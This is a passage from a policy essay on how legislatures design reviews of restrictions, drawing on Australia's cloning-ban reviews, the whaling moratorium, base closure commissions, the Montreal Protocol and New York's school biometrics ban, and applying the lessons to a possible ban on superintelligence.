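A review body could instead publish the break-even probability and let legislators judge whether the restriction reduces the risk by more than that. In the hypothetical case above, it would report that another year of the ban is justified if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.03 percentage points. Legislators would then at least know that they disagree about how much the ban reduces the risk. One might think it prevents nothing because China will build the same systems anyway, and vote to end it, while another might think a year of safety research would cut the risk by a whole percentage point, and vote to keep it.

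This approach also partly addresses the worry that benefits are easier to price than disasters. When nobody can estimate the probability of a disaster, the report states how large that probability would have to be to justify the restriction, so readers don't mistake a missing estimate for zero. US federal guidance has recommended such calculations since 2003 for effects that agencies cannot quantify, and the Department of Homeland Security has used them for rules meant to prevent terrorist attacks.

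The break-even probability also has weaknesses. Few people have a feel for the difference between 0.03% and 0.003%, and such a small number may persuade legislators that any imaginable disaster justifies any ban. Reviewers should therefore explain what would produce a reduction of that size, such as a particular research result they expect within the year. They also still need a value for L, which includes a judgment about future generations. The legislature should set that value in advance, or reviewers should show the result for several values, as in the table above.

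A single number is also easy to misuse, as South Australia's A$33 million was. The law should require the formal findings and every official summary to give the lowest and highest estimates together, along with the assumption that accounts for most of the gap. Anderson's review could have done this in one sentence, by stating that the ban had cost farmers between A$11 million and A$33 million, depending mainly on how much more canola the GM seed would have produced.

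## Advisory reviews and what legislators did with them

South Australia's upper house was free to reject the review of the crop ban, and did so for more than a year. Most reviews of restrictions are advisory, and legislators have good reasons to prefer them. Voters can remove a legislator but not a panel of experts. Terms of reference also exclude some issues, as Anderson's excluded health and the environment, and someone has to weigh those issues. An advisory panel is easier to set up honestly, because parties have less reason to fight over seats that carry no power.

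A less respectable reason to order an advisory review is that it postpones a decision. If legislators dislike the findings, they can ignore them and lose only the money spent on the report.

Advice is harder to ignore when the report is public and goes straight to the legislature, the reviewers agree, and their proposals are specific enough to turn into a bill. But someone with the power to force a vote also has to want one. Australia's parliament adopted a panel's advice on cloning after the cabinet had refused it. The governments in the International Whaling Commission set aside the unanimous advice of their own scientists.

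### Australia's review of its cloning ban

In December 2002 Australia's federal parliament banned all human cloning, including reproductive cloning, which aims at the birth of a child, and the cloning of embryos for research. In research cloning, scientists replace the nucleus of an egg with one from a skin cell or other body cell, let the embryo grow for a few days, and try to extract stem cells, which can turn into many kinds of tissue. A companion law allowed licensed research on embryos left over from fertility treatment.

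Each law contained a review clause, which the Legislation Review Committee (2005) reprinted in its report. The minister had to choose the reviewers with the agreement of every state. Within three years, the reviewers had to report to both houses of parliament and to the council of federal and state leaders. They had to consider new fertility techniques, medical research and the therapies it might produce, and community standards. They also had to consult the governments and a broad range of experts, set out those views as far as practicable, and recommend amendments. The clause allowed them to recommend loosening or tightening the ban but set no burden of proof.

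The minister for ageing, Julie Bishop, appointed a six-member committee in June 2005. John Lockhart, a retired judge, chaired it. The other members were a neurologist, a neuroscientist, a clinical ethicist, a professor of health law, and Barry Marshall, a gastroenterologist who won a Nobel Prize that October. The committee received 1,035 submissions and held hearings around the country. It delivered 54 consensus recommendations on December 19, the last day its terms of reference allowed.

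Most of the review's first fourteen recommendations would keep existing rules, including the ban on reproductive cloning. The twenty-third would allow scientists to clone embryos for research under license, as long as nobody implanted the embryos or let them develop beyond 14 days. The reviewers also wanted to let scientists use animal eggs for this, because human eggs are scarce and donating them carries risks for women.

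Since the law set no burden of proof, the reviewers set their own. They reasoned that the greater an activity's potential benefits, the more serious and widely shared the ethical objections must be to justify a ban, and that a wide range of ethical views weakens the case for making an activity a crime. Because Australians plainly disagreed about embryos, this reasoning greatly influenced the outcome. It put the burden on the ban's defenders. The European Commission's later choice of method for reviewing its AI bans had the opposite effect. In both cases, legislators had left the choice to the reviewers.

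The reviewers also pointed out that fertility clinics already produced embryos that were later destroyed, and that most people accepted this. They wrote that allowing the clinics' practice while forbidding research cloning would appear to attach more importance to treating infertility than to treating other diseases. Opponents rejected the comparison, saying that a clinic creates each embryo in the hope of a pregnancy, whereas a scientist would create a cloned embryo in order to destroy it.

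### Complaints about the panel

During a 2006 Senate inquiry, eight senators from four parties signed a chapter of objections, the Senate Community Affairs Committee's *The case against* (2006). Several witnesses had called Lockhart's panel "stacked" and quoted members who had spoken in favor of research cloning before 2002. James Sherley, a stem cell scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected that nobody on the panel had expertise in stem cells. Others complained that the reviewers had relied on a favorable telephone poll and ignored a Swinburne University study in which most Australians were uncomfortable with cloning embryos for research. Most submissions to the review had also opposed such cloning.

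Opponents made a more awkward complaint about the science and wanted the panel to withdraw and amend its report. The only researcher who claimed to have extracted stem cells from cloned human embryos was Hwang Woo-suk of South Korea, and his fraud came to light within days of the report. Peter Schofield, the panel's neuroscientist, answered that the panel had not depended on any single study.

The panel's defenders had the stronger case on some points. In the Senate Community Affairs Committee's *The majority Report* (2006), senators pointed out that every state had accepted the members and that most witnesses rejected Sherley's attack. They also answered the demand for proof that cloned stem cells could treat people by noting that nobody could produce it in Australia while the research was illegal. *Regulating stem cell research and human cloning in an Australian context* (2008), a scholarly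 account, faults the review for valuing science above other considerations but reports that even opponents thought it wide-ranging.

The complaint about balance is harder to dismiss. When the House of Representatives voted on research cloning a year later, 57% were in favor. Six people drawn at random from that chamber would all have been in favor only about 3% of the time. This does not prove that anyone stacked the panel, because experts are not a random draw and six months of discussion can lead people to agree. But the panel had no known opponent of research cloning, despite the rule that every state must agree. That made its unanimity less informative and gave the cabinet an easy reason to discount the result.

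### The cabinet's refusal and the free vote

Lockhart died in January 2006, a few weeks after delivering the report, and his deputy, the law professor Loane Skene, defended it publicly. That June the cabinet rejected the advice, according to JURIST's *Australia PM allows parliamentary free vote on stem cell cloning ban* (2006). Prime Minister John Howard said only that the government was "not disposed to make any changes", the Progress Educational Trust reported. Nick Minchin, the government's leader in the Senate, cited Hwang's fraud and the clear view parliament had taken four years earlier. Howard also commissioned a second report from a Canberra consulting firm, which BioEdge's *Another report thrown into Australian stem cell debate* described as an apparent attempt to blindside the supporters of change.

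The law did not require the cabinet to answer the 54 recommendations individually. If it had, "no changes" would have been an awkward reply, because many of the proposals were routine and practical, such as a simpler license form for training in fertility clinics and prompt filling of vacancies on the licensing committee.

But the reviewers had reported to parliament as well as to the minister, so every member had proposals that could be turned into a bill. Senator Natasha Stott Despoja of the small Democrats party had announced in March that she would sponsor one, and the Labor senator Ruth Webber joined her. Stott Despoja and Webber (2006), in *Additional comments*, wrote that they wanted a public debate on a question the cabinet had settled in private. Some of Howard's backbenchers wanted a vote too. Howard was still resisting change in early August, but just over a week later he allowed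 a free vote, in which parties do not tell their members how to vote. Kay Patterson, a former health minister from his party, then introduced the bill that parliament debated.

McKeown, Lundie and Woods (2008), in *Conscience Votes in the Federal Parliament since 1996*, published the divisions by party:

| Party | Senate, for–against | House, for–against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labor | 17–8 | 43–16 |
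| Liberal | 10–20 | 38–32 |
| Nationals | 0–3 | 1–11 |
| Others | 7–1 | 0–3 |
| Total | 34–32 | 82–62 |

The Senate passed the bill on November 7 and the House on December 6. If one senator had switched sides, the Senate vote would have been tied and the bill would have failed. Howard and the new Labor leader, Kevin Rudd, both voted against it. Howard told the House that people have to "take a stand for some absolutes in our society", according to CBS News' *Aussie Lawmakers End Ban On Human Cloning*.

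In both chambers, most members of the governing coalition of Liberals and Nationals who voted opposed the bill. If the coalition had required all its members to vote with that majority, the bill would have failed in both chambers. The reviewers' advice therefore became law because party leaders let members vote freely, which a review clause cannot guarantee. The outcome also depended on who was in parliament. Women in the Senate voted 20 to 4 in favor, while men voted 28 to 14 against.

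Legislators faced pressure even in a free vote. Senator Linda Kirk said that a union leader had warned her about her support for stem cell research, and that Labor then dropped her as a candidate because of it. Another Labor source blamed her low profile. The states then had to pass matching laws. Before the vote in New South Wales, Sydney's Catholic archbishop warned that Catholic politicians who supported cloning would face consequences for their place in the church. The state's lower house passed the bill 65 to 26.

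Parliament rejected the panel's proposal to let scientists create cloned embryos with animal eggs. The New Atlantis, an American journal whose account is critical of the bill, reports that a late amendment against human-animal hybrids secured the bill's passage. Parliament also raised the maximum sentence for most offenses to 15 years. Even so, most of the recommendations became law, according to Skene (2008) in *The Lockhart Committee*. Because the review was advisory, legislators could adopt the panel's main proposal and drop the one that would have lost them the vote.

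### The second review

The 2006 law required another review after three years, and parliament expanded its scope. The new reviewers also had to analyze any research or clinical practice that the restrictions had prevented, a modest version of a duty to report forgone benefits.

In December 2010 the government appointed a panel of five, chaired by Peter Heerey, another retired judge. This time the panel included a likely opponent, Kevin McGovern, a Catholic priest who directed a center for health ethics. The other members were Ian Frazer, a cancer researcher; Faye Thompson, a midwife who wrote on ethics; and Skene, who was now reviewing a policy she had helped to write and had defended in public. Her experience was useful, but the review could still have drawn on it under a clause that barred former members from sitting again and let them give evidence.

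The Legislation Review Committee's *Report of the Independent Review of the Prohibition of Human Cloning* (2011) contains 33 recommendations. Public interest had dropped, and the committee received 264 submissions. All five members wanted reproductive cloning to remain a crime, but they split on research cloning, and a majority recommended leaving the 2006 rules unchanged. They noted, though, that research cloning had made little progress in animals or people, and said the licensing committee should consider this before approving more of it. In 2007 scientists had learned to make ordinary human body cells behave much like embryonic stem cells without creating an embryo, a method that offered many of the same benefits with fewer ethical objections.

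A laboratory in Oregon first produced stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013. The benefits that had persuaded Lockhart's panel were slow to arrive, and some came from a different method. Nobody could have known in 2005 which method would work, so this outcome does not show that lifting the ban was a mistake. A second review is valuable in such cases because it can compare what the first panel hoped for with what happened.

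Comparing the two panels also suggests a drawback of balance. Heerey's panel was harder to call stacked, but it could not give parliament unanimous advice on the question people cared about most. I would still choose a balanced panel, because a split panel with a reasoned minority shows legislators where the disagreement lies, and they can discount a unanimous report from like-minded people anyway.

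Heerey's panel asked for a review every five years. NHMRC, the national medical research council, records that the report reached parliament in July 2011, but no third independent review seems to have followed in 2016 or 2021. The panel's majority had also advised against changing the rules on embryos with DNA from more than two people. Parliament changed them in 2022, again on a free vote, to let families avoid passing on mitochondrial disease, a group of inherited disorders that can kill children. Legislators can ignore a review's advice or find that it has become outdated, and if no new review is due, they have to find fresh evidence themselves.

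### The whaling moratorium

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, the body of governments that regulates whaling under a 1946 treaty, voted 25 to 7 to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. The 78% majority met the treaty's three-quarters requirement for such a change. A clause in the decision required the commission to keep the zero limits under review based on the best scientific advice and, by 1990 at the latest, to assess the effects on whale stocks and consider setting other limits.

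Earlier catch limits had failed because they depended on facts about whales, such as birth and death rates, that nobody could measure well. The commission's scientific committee, made up mostly of scientists nominated by governments, therefore looked for a rule that would be safe even if scientists were wrong about the biology. Five teams designed competing methods. The committee tested each one on simulated whale populations through a hundred years of hunting and deliberately included errors, such as old catch records that missed half the whales killed.

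The winning method, the Revised Management Procedure, needs only past catches and population estimates from surveys at sea, with their margins of error. The less certain the estimate, the lower the permitted catch. If a population appears to be below 54% of its size before whaling, the limit is zero. If nobody carries out a new survey for several years, the limit shrinks towards zero. Whalers who want to keep hunting therefore have to keep funding surveys. A cap on AI training runs could include a similar requirement.

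The committee had not finished the work by 1990, although it had assessed some populations, including the Antarctic minke whale, which it put at about 760,000. In 1992 the commission accepted the main part of the method in principle. In 1993 the committee completed the remaining technical parts and unanimously recommended the whole method, but the commission declined to adopt it. The committee's chair, the British biologist Philip Hammond, resigned, asking in his letter what the point was of having a scientific committee if governments treated its unanimous recommendations on such an important matter with contempt.

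A year later the commission accepted the method but decided not to use it until governments had also agreed on a system of inspectors and observers. At the same meeting it made the Southern Ocean a whale sanctuary, which banned commercial whaling there regardless of the method's results. Talks about inspection continued until they collapsed in 2006, and the moratorium is still in force.

Defenders of this outcome say the scientists answered a different question from the one that divided governments. The procedure shows how many whales people can kill without depleting a population, but it cannot show whether people should kill whales at all or whether an explosive harpoon is acceptably humane. Several governments, including Australia's and New Zealand's, opposed commercial whaling regardless of how many whales there were.

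A catch limit also couldn't help if whalers ignored it. Within months of Hammond's resignation, Russian scientists began to reveal that Soviet fleets had killed roughly 180,000 more whales than they reported, mostly in the 1950s and 1960s. The simulations allowed for inaccurate records of past catches, but no formula can restrain a fleet that lies about what it is catching now. I think the governments that insisted on inspection first were right on this point.

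The defense based on values is weaker, because those governments had agreed to a clause about stocks and scientific advice. If their real objection was moral, the whaling countries spent a decade supplying evidence that could never have answered it. Norway, which had lodged a formal objection and was not bound by the moratorium, resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan proposed a return to limited whaling in 2018, lost by 41 votes to 27, and left the commission the next year. Both countries now set their own catch limits.

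The voting rule also protected the moratorium, because lifting it takes three-quarters of the votes. Patterson's bill won 52% of the vote in the Senate and 57% in the House, so it would have failed in both under the same rule. But the rule cannot fully explain why the moratorium survived, because Japan fell short of even a simple majority in 2018. By then the commission had many members with no whaling industry.

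An AI treaty could easily repeat this. Some governments would support a ban on superintelligence because nobody can control it yet, and others because they don't want machines to replace human work or judgment. A review of the control problem could satisfy the first group but not the second. If both grounds are real, the drafters should write both into the clause and have a body that can speak for the public review the second. The original agreement should also include inspection. Otherwise, a state that wants to prevent any loosening can stall by never agreeing on how to verify it.

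### Reviews of occupational licenses

American states have used advisory reviews on a much larger scale. Occupational licensing restricts who can work as, for example, a barber or a funeral director, and about a fifth to a quarter of American workers need a license of some kind. Starting with Colorado in 1976, about three dozen states passed laws that would end many of their agencies, including licensing boards, unless legislators renewed them. State analysts would first review each board and advise whether the public still needed it.

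Legislators almost always kept the license. Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons reported in the *Monthly Labor Review* in 2015 that they could find only eight cases in forty years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation. That count includes repeals for any reason, so the number that followed a reviewer's advice can be no higher. Some of the repeals did not last. Alabama, for example, stopped licensing barbers in 1983 and started again in 2013.

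Calculating a success rate from the eight repeals would require a national count of the reviews that advised repeal. Many reviewers recommended renewal. But state analysts are hard to convince that licenses are necessary. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against licensing, examined nearly 500 state reviews of proposals for new regulation and found that the analysts declined to recommend licensing about 80% of the time. They seem unlikely to judge existing licenses much more favorably.

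The usual explanation is that license holders attend hearings and their customers do not, because a barber may lose a good deal of income if anyone can cut hair without a license, while each customer would save a few dollars. Companies with charters to build advanced AI would have the same advantage over the public at a review.

Reviewers were not always right, and legislators who rejected their advice were not always captured. Colorado stopped licensing funeral directors in 1983. Forty years later, investigators found about 190 decaying bodies at a funeral home in the state, and in 2024 legislators voted to bring licenses back. A license might not have prevented this, but the case shows why a legislator may hesitate to follow advice to repeal, since people will remember the vote rather than the savings if something goes wrong.

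### A duty to respond

Britain's Climate Change Committee has no power to make the government do anything, yet ministers find it hard to ignore because they have to answer it. Parliament created the committee in the Climate Change Act 2008. It has a chair and between five and eight members, most of them scientists and economists, whom the United Kingdom's four governments appoint jointly. It also has its own staff. The Act sets out the following steps:

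1. The committee recommends a level for each "carbon budget", a limit on the country's total emissions over five years. It does this about twelve years before the budget begins.
2. The minister must take this advice into account before proposing a budget to Parliament, and must publish reasons if the proposed level differs from the committee's.
3. Both houses vote on the proposal.
4. By June 30 each year, the committee reports to Parliament on progress and on what else the government needs to do.
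5. By October 15, the government must give Parliament a response to the points the committee has raised.

The committee can then challenge the government's reasons in its next report. Lockhart's panel could not do this because it dissolved when it delivered its report, and its surviving members had to defend the work in their own time.

Governments of different parties set each of the first six carbon budgets at the level the committee recommended. In 2011 ministers argued over the fourth, which the Treasury and the business department thought too expensive. The government adopted the recommended level but promised to review it in 2014. The committee then advised that nothing had happened to justify loosening the budget, and ministers left it unchanged. In May 2019 the committee recommended that Britain aim for net zero emissions by 2050, and Parliament made the target law in less than two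 months.

The committee has had much less influence on what governments do from year to year. In its 2019 progress report, it judged that ministers had fully delivered only one of the 25 policies it had called critical a year earlier. In 2024 it found credible plans for only a third of the emission cuts needed to meet the 2030 target. Ministers readily accept a limit that will bind their successors in twelve years, but they are slower to insulate houses or change farm subsidies because those measures cost money and lose votes now.

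It is hard to measure how much of even the first result is due to the committee's influence, because the committee knows what ministers are likely to accept and may set its advice accordingly. British emissions have roughly halved since 1990, but much of that fall came from closing coal plants, which European rules and a carbon tax also encouraged. Alina Averchenkova, Sam Fankhauser and Jared Finnegan studied how members of Parliament used the committee's work in debate. They found that politicians from the main parties treated it as a trusted source and often used it to press the government to do more. This is good evidence that the committee influences debate, but not that it changes outcomes.

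A duty to respond also helps outsiders, since campaigners can quote a minister's reply a year later. The Act separately requires ministers to have plans for meeting the budgets, and the High Court ruled in 2022 and again in 2024 that those plans did not comply with the law. The committee's published assessments helped show where the plans fell short.

The committee's advice can lead to looser rules as well as tighter ones. Scotland had its own legal target of cutting emissions by 75% by 2030. In March 2024 the committee told Scottish ministers that this was no longer credible. The ministers announced within weeks that they would drop the target, and the Scottish parliament changed the law that November. The committee could say this without appearing to favour polluters because it had spent years urging faster cuts. A review body for an AI ban would need a similar reputation before a government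 could safely follow its advice to lift any part of the ban.

Parliament can end the arrangement whenever it wants. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act if her party returned to power. Seventeen years of public answers did not prevent that threat to the committee, though repeal would at least require an open vote.

For an AI restriction, a named minister or agency head should have to respond to each recommendation separately, so that the government cannot write at length about the easy ones and skip the most important. "Accepted in principle" should not count as an answer unless the government also gives a date and names who will act. The whaling commission accepted its scientists' method in principle and has never used it. The reviewers should be able to publish a short assessment of the response, so the panel, or at least a small staff, has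 to stay in place after the report is finished.

The duty to respond in writing is likely to work best on modest requests, such as money for a research program or access to a company's models. It is uncomfortable for a minister to explain in writing why the government won't pay for tests that would show whether a ban is still needed. The duty will do less for a recommendation to end the ban. A government that wants to keep the ban can answer in one paragraph that it isn't yet satisfied, and repeat that answer after every review.

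## Binding reviews, deadlines and what happens if nobody acts

A government can meet its duty to respond by answering "not yet" after every review. Legislators who want a review to end in a decision have to give its findings more force, which they can do in roughly four ways.

| Arrangement | What legislators do | If they do nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guaranteed vote | Vote by a deadline, and may amend the proposal | The restriction stays as it is |
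| All-or-nothing vote | Vote yes or no on the whole proposal | The restriction stays as it is |
| Effect unless blocked | Pass a measure to stop the findings | The findings become law |
| Direct power | Nothing, though they can reverse the change later | The reviewers have already changed the rule |

A guaranteed vote stops a committee chair from keeping a proposal off the floor, but a majority can still rewrite it. An all-or-nothing vote, which the US Congress has used for trade agreements since the 1970s, also stops members from removing the unpopular parts. A review is binding only if its findings take effect unless legislators block them, or if the reviewers can make the decision themselves. In the first case, the people who want no change have to assemble a majority. In the second, legislators have no part in the decision, as when the Bank of England sets interest rates.

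### The base closure commissions

The best-known American example is the closing of military bases. Presidents once closed them largely as they saw fit, but in 1977 Congress required long studies that opponents could challenge in court. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)*, this effectively stopped the Pentagon from closing large bases in the United States. In 1988 Congress tried a commission appointed by the defense secretary. It worked but drew complaints of partisanship, so from 1990 the president nominated the commissioners in consultation with congressional leaders, and the Senate confirmed them.

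For the most recent round, in 2005, the Pentagon first published a 20-year plan for its forces, an inventory of its bases, and criteria that put military value ahead of savings and local jobs. Officials had to certify that their data were accurate. In May the defense secretary sent 190 recommendations to nine commissioners, who had about four months and a staff of more than 100 to review them. They could change an item only if the secretary had deviated substantially from the criteria and the force plan. GAO's *Military Bases* (2013) records that they accepted 119 recommendations unchanged, altered 58, rejected 13 and added five of their own. They kept open a naval shipyard in Maine that the Navy had wanted to close.

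The president had to accept all 182 items or send the list back. President Bush accepted it on September 15. Congress then had about 45 days to reject the whole list by a joint resolution, which the president could veto. The law also set committee deadlines. The Congressional Research Service explains that these kept anyone from delaying or killing such a resolution in committee. The House defeated the resolution to reject the list by 324 votes to 85. The list became binding on November 9, and the Pentagon had six years to carry it out.

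Doing nothing had opposite effects at different stages. If the president had not approved a list by early November, the round would have ended and every base would have stayed open. Once the president approved a list, the bases on it would close unless Congress acted. The drafter of an AI review can likewise choose a separate default for each stage.

The table combines Pentagon figures for the first four rounds, from EPA's *Comparing BRAC Rounds* (2013), with GAO's figures for 2005.

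| Round | Major bases closed | One-time cost, $ billion | Estimated yearly savings, $ billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1988 | 16 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1991 | 26 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| 1993 | 28 | 7.6 | 2.6 |
| 1995 | 27 | 6.5 | 1.7 |
| 2005 | 24 | 35.1 | 3.8 |

The first four rounds closed 97 of 495 major domestic bases, according to GAO, after a decade in which the Pentagon had closed almost none. On these figures, those rounds paid for themselves in about three years, while the 2005 round needed about nine. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process* (2025) reports GAO's 2022 conclusion that the Pentagon's savings estimates for past rounds were probably no longer valid.

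Bundling worked because each closure hurt one area badly and saved everyone else a little. In separate votes, the member for that area would have fought hard, and colleagues with bases of their own would have had reason to help. With a single list, most members had nothing to lose by letting it through, and the rest could vote against it without stopping it. A lawyer in a U.S. Supreme Court case said the single package was meant to end "cherry-picking". Most members also agreed that the country had too many bases after the Cold War, and disagreed mainly about which ones to close.

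In 2005 the Pentagon took bundling too far by combining several closures into single recommendations without giving the cost of each. The total cost rose from the commission's estimate of $21 billion to $35.1 billion. The commissioners also made some outcomes depend on later events, so Congress had to accept those items before anyone knew what they would involve. The Pentagon asked for another round of closures in every budget request for fiscal years 2013 to 2018, and Congress refused each time.

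In 1994 the U.S. Supreme Court held that judges could not review claims that officials had broken the base closure law's procedures. The Court reasoned that the commission's report had no direct consequences until the president approved it, and that the law left approval to the president's discretion. If the drafters of an AI review want courts to enforce its procedures, the statute should expressly allow people to sue.

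### Whether an AI ban can be bundled

A ban on superintelligence is one item, so there is nothing to bundle it with. Its costs and its protection are also spread across the whole country. Opponents of lifting the ban would share the same objection everywhere, unlike opponents of a base closure list, who had scattered local grievances. The two sides would also disagree about whether the ban should end at all, and packaging the question would not settle that.

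Under a law like the Sanders–Casar bill, reviewers could propose a single package that raises the computing threshold for advanced AI, removes one of the six precursor traits, and requires tougher outside tests from companies with charters. Supporters of looser rules and supporters of tighter rules would each get something they wanted, but neither side could accept only the parts it liked.

But legislators may also approve a dangerous item because it is packaged with popular ones. If Congress closes the wrong base, it can spend money to build another, but it may have no remedy if it lets developers release the wrong system. Legislators should therefore vote separately on any irreversible change, and reviewers should state the expected cost and risk of each item in a package.

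### A board that never met

In 2010 Congress gave similar force to the Independent Payment Advisory Board, which was supposed to slow spending in Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans. *The Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB)* (Hahn, Davis and Liu, 2017) describes how it would have worked. Each year Medicare's chief actuary compared the projected growth in spending per person with a target. If projected growth exceeded the target, the board's 15 members were to propose cuts. The health secretary then had to make those cuts unless Congress passed a law that either saved as much another way or ended the process.

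Congress had anticipated that a president or the Senate might leave the seats empty. If the board produced no proposal, the health secretary had to write one, which would take effect in the same way. On paper, this was a strong safeguard against the kind of vacancies that disabled the privacy board.

The actuary never found that spending was growing too fast, so no president nominated anyone. In 2015 and 2016, Medicare's trustees projected that the board would have to act in 2017. New data then pushed the date back to 2021, and Congress abolished the board in February 2018.

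The Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB) drew opposition without ever acting. The law forbade it to ration care, raise premiums or cut benefits, so most of the savings would have had to come from hospitals, doctors, insurers and drug companies. AJMC's *Goodbye, IPAB* (2018) describes almost universal opposition from the medical world, and the American Medical Association's *Independent Payment Advisory Board* still lists the repeal as one of the association's successes. The Congressional Budget Office called the mechanism "essentially a one-sided bet", because the board could reduce spending but never increase it. The office estimated that abolishing the board would add $17.5 billion to Medicare spending from 2022 to 2027.

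The base closure commissions had several advantages over the payment board. Each commission dissolved after finishing its list, most districts were unharmed, and the Pentagon wanted the closures. The payment board was permanent, threatened health care providers in every district, and had no members to defend it. A standing review body for AI would be more like the payment board, and if its findings could only tighten the restrictions, every developer would have a reason to want it abolished. The review body should at least start work immediately, so that it has members and a public record before it has to reach an unpopular conclusion.

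### Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol

Governments can also keep the final decision and still bind the governments that disagree with it. Under the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, they must assess the treaty's limits at least every four years. At least a year before each assessment, they convene expert panels on science, the environment, technology and economics, and the panels have a year to report.

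Governments can use the assessment to adjust the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. They must try to reach consensus. If they fail, an adjustment needs two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. It then binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice. No national parliament has to ratify it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

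The original treaty would only have halved the use of chlorofluorocarbons, the main chemicals concerned, by the late 1990s. Governments agreed in 1990 to end production by 2000, and in 1992 richer countries brought the date forward to 1996. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. Nearly all the adjustments tightened the limits. But in 2018 governments also allowed small amounts of some weaker ozone-depleting chemicals for a few more purposes, including rocket engines and the treatment of burns.

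The ozone treaty had two advantages that an AI treaty would lack. Stricter limits created a market for substitutes that chemical companies could sell, and satellites could measure the ozone layer directly. The treaty's split between adjustments and amendments would still suit AI. Governments could adjust a numerical cap on training runs by a large majority after an expert assessment, while changing the definition of superintelligence would require an amendment. The MIRI draft already lets a majority of its council change the numbers. It could add the ozone treaty's double majority by requiring a majority both of countries that host leading developers and of the rest, so that neither group could impose a change on the other.

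### What a legislature cannot give away

Later legislators can remove whatever force a law gives to a review. The 2010 law provided a fast procedure for ending the payment board's powers, but only for a resolution that used the exact wording prescribed and was introduced by February 1, 2017. A year later, Congress abolished the board in an ordinary budget law. The 2010 law also required three-fifths of all senators to agree before the Senate could consider weaker cuts, but Hahn and colleagues doubted that such a restriction would hold.

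Guaranteed votes are also fragile because each house of Congress controls its own procedure, even where a statute sets it out. At the start of the 2013, 2015 and 2017 sessions, the House voted not to apply the special rules for the payment board's proposals. A future House could likewise set aside the rules guaranteeing a vote on AI.

The US Constitution also limits how Congress can block a finding. Since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, one chamber alone cannot cancel an executive decision. Both chambers must pass a measure and send it to the president, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority in each. Congress would therefore find it very hard to block a binding finding that the president supports.

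Congress must also give anyone who makes rules on its behalf an "intelligible principle" to follow. Laws have usually met this requirement easily, but an instruction to "end the ban when it is no longer needed" would invite a challenge. The president could probably remove reviewers with direct power at will after *Trump v. Slaughter*. The base closure law largely avoided these problems because its commission only made recommendations and the president decided. This arrangement is probably the safest way to give reviewers' findings legal effect in the United States, although it lets a hostile president stop any change.

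Treaty bodies face a further obstacle in that American courts might refuse to enforce their decisions. When Congress wrote the Montreal Protocol into US law in 1990, it accepted future adjustments in advance. But the treaty's members also make lesser decisions, such as how much methyl bromide, a pesticide, each country may keep using where farmers have no good substitute. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), an environmental group argued before the D.C. Circuit that the agency had allowed more methyl bromide than these decisions permitted. The judges held that they could not enforce the decisions as law. They reasoned that if the decisions were law, Congress might have handed lawmaking to an international body or let a treaty change without the Senate's consent.

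The judges did not rule on whether Congress could accept adjustments to a treaty in advance. An American law that implements an AI treaty should therefore state which later changes apply in the United States, though a court might still object. Congress can also reverse its acceptance. In 1998 it tied the American phase-out of methyl bromide to the treaty's schedule as it stood on October 21 of that year.

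Other countries set different limits on what legislators can delegate. Britain's Parliament can repeal any law by a simple majority, and it can also let ministers amend Acts by regulation. Germany's constitution requires a statute to define the content, purpose and scope of any power to make regulations, and its constitutional court reserves essential decisions for parliament. EU legislators can let the Commission change only the "non-essential elements" of a law. This limit may help explain why the Commission can amend the AI Act's high-risk list but not its bans. It would be hard to argue that ending a ban on superintelligence is a non-essential change.

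### New York's ban on biometrics in schools

Even if a review isn't binding, legislators have to decide what happens if it comes late. New York's legislature set a default rule for this in one of the few AI restrictions that officials have reviewed, and the rule's effect is easy to see.

In January 2020 the school district in Lockport, near Buffalo, switched on a facial recognition system. Foss (2023) writes in *Amid moratorium, state issues report on use of biometrics in school settings* that the system used 300 cameras to compare the faces of people entering the district's schools with a list of people it had barred. The New York Civil Liberties Union, on behalf of two parents, sued the state education department, which had approved the system. That December, Governor Andrew Cuomo signed a ban that ended the dispute.

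The ban extended far beyond Lockport's cameras, barring schools from buying or using any technology that identified people by their bodies or voices, for any purpose. Student Privacy Compass' *New York Hits Pause on Biometric Technology in Schools* (2021) points out that this included the fingerprint readers that some schools had used for lunch payments for more than 20 years. It was unclear whether a school could keep tablets with a face login if it turned that feature off. The ban also conflicted with the fingerprint checks that schools must run on new employees, so legislators added an exception within weeks.

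The ban was to last until July 1, 2022, or until the state education commissioner authorized the technology, whichever came later. The commissioner could not authorize it until the state's technology office, in consultation with the education department, had published a report on twelve topics. The office had not published the report by July 2022, so the ban continued.

The report appeared on August 7, 2023, thirteen months after that date. It warned that facial recognition might misidentify women, children and people of color more often. It also cited research that 70% of school shooters between 1980 and 2019 were current students. A system for spotting outsiders would not stop them unless someone had already identified them as a threat. According to Time, the technology office concluded that the risks "may outweigh the benefits". The office considered digital fingerprinting less risky and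 sometimes useful. Jake Parker, a security industry lobbyist, told Foss that the report relied on outdated research and that the newest systems had mostly solved the problem of unequal error rates.

On September 27 New York State's education commissioner, Betty Rosa, issued an order that kept the ban on facial recognition, partly because she had little information about real cases in which the technology had helped to prevent violence. The order let schools decide for themselves whether to use other biometrics, after considering privacy, civil rights, effectiveness and parents' views.

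The decision was reasonable on the evidence, and the review did what reviews of a broad ban should do: it separated what worried people from the other things the ban covered. But the process was hardly independent, because the department that had approved Lockport's system also helped with the report and made the decision. The new ban lasts until a commissioner issues another order, and no date is set for another review. As long as New York's schools obey the ban, any evidence that facial recognition prevents violence in schools will have to come from elsewhere.

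#### How the default changed the incentives

Under New York's rule, each month of delay kept every biometric system out of schools for another month. There is no sign that anyone stalled on purpose, but opponents of facial recognition had no reason to hurry the report, and officials faced no consequence for being late. Schools that wanted fingerprint readers for lunch payments waited almost fifteen months after July 2022 for permission that turned out to be uncontroversial.

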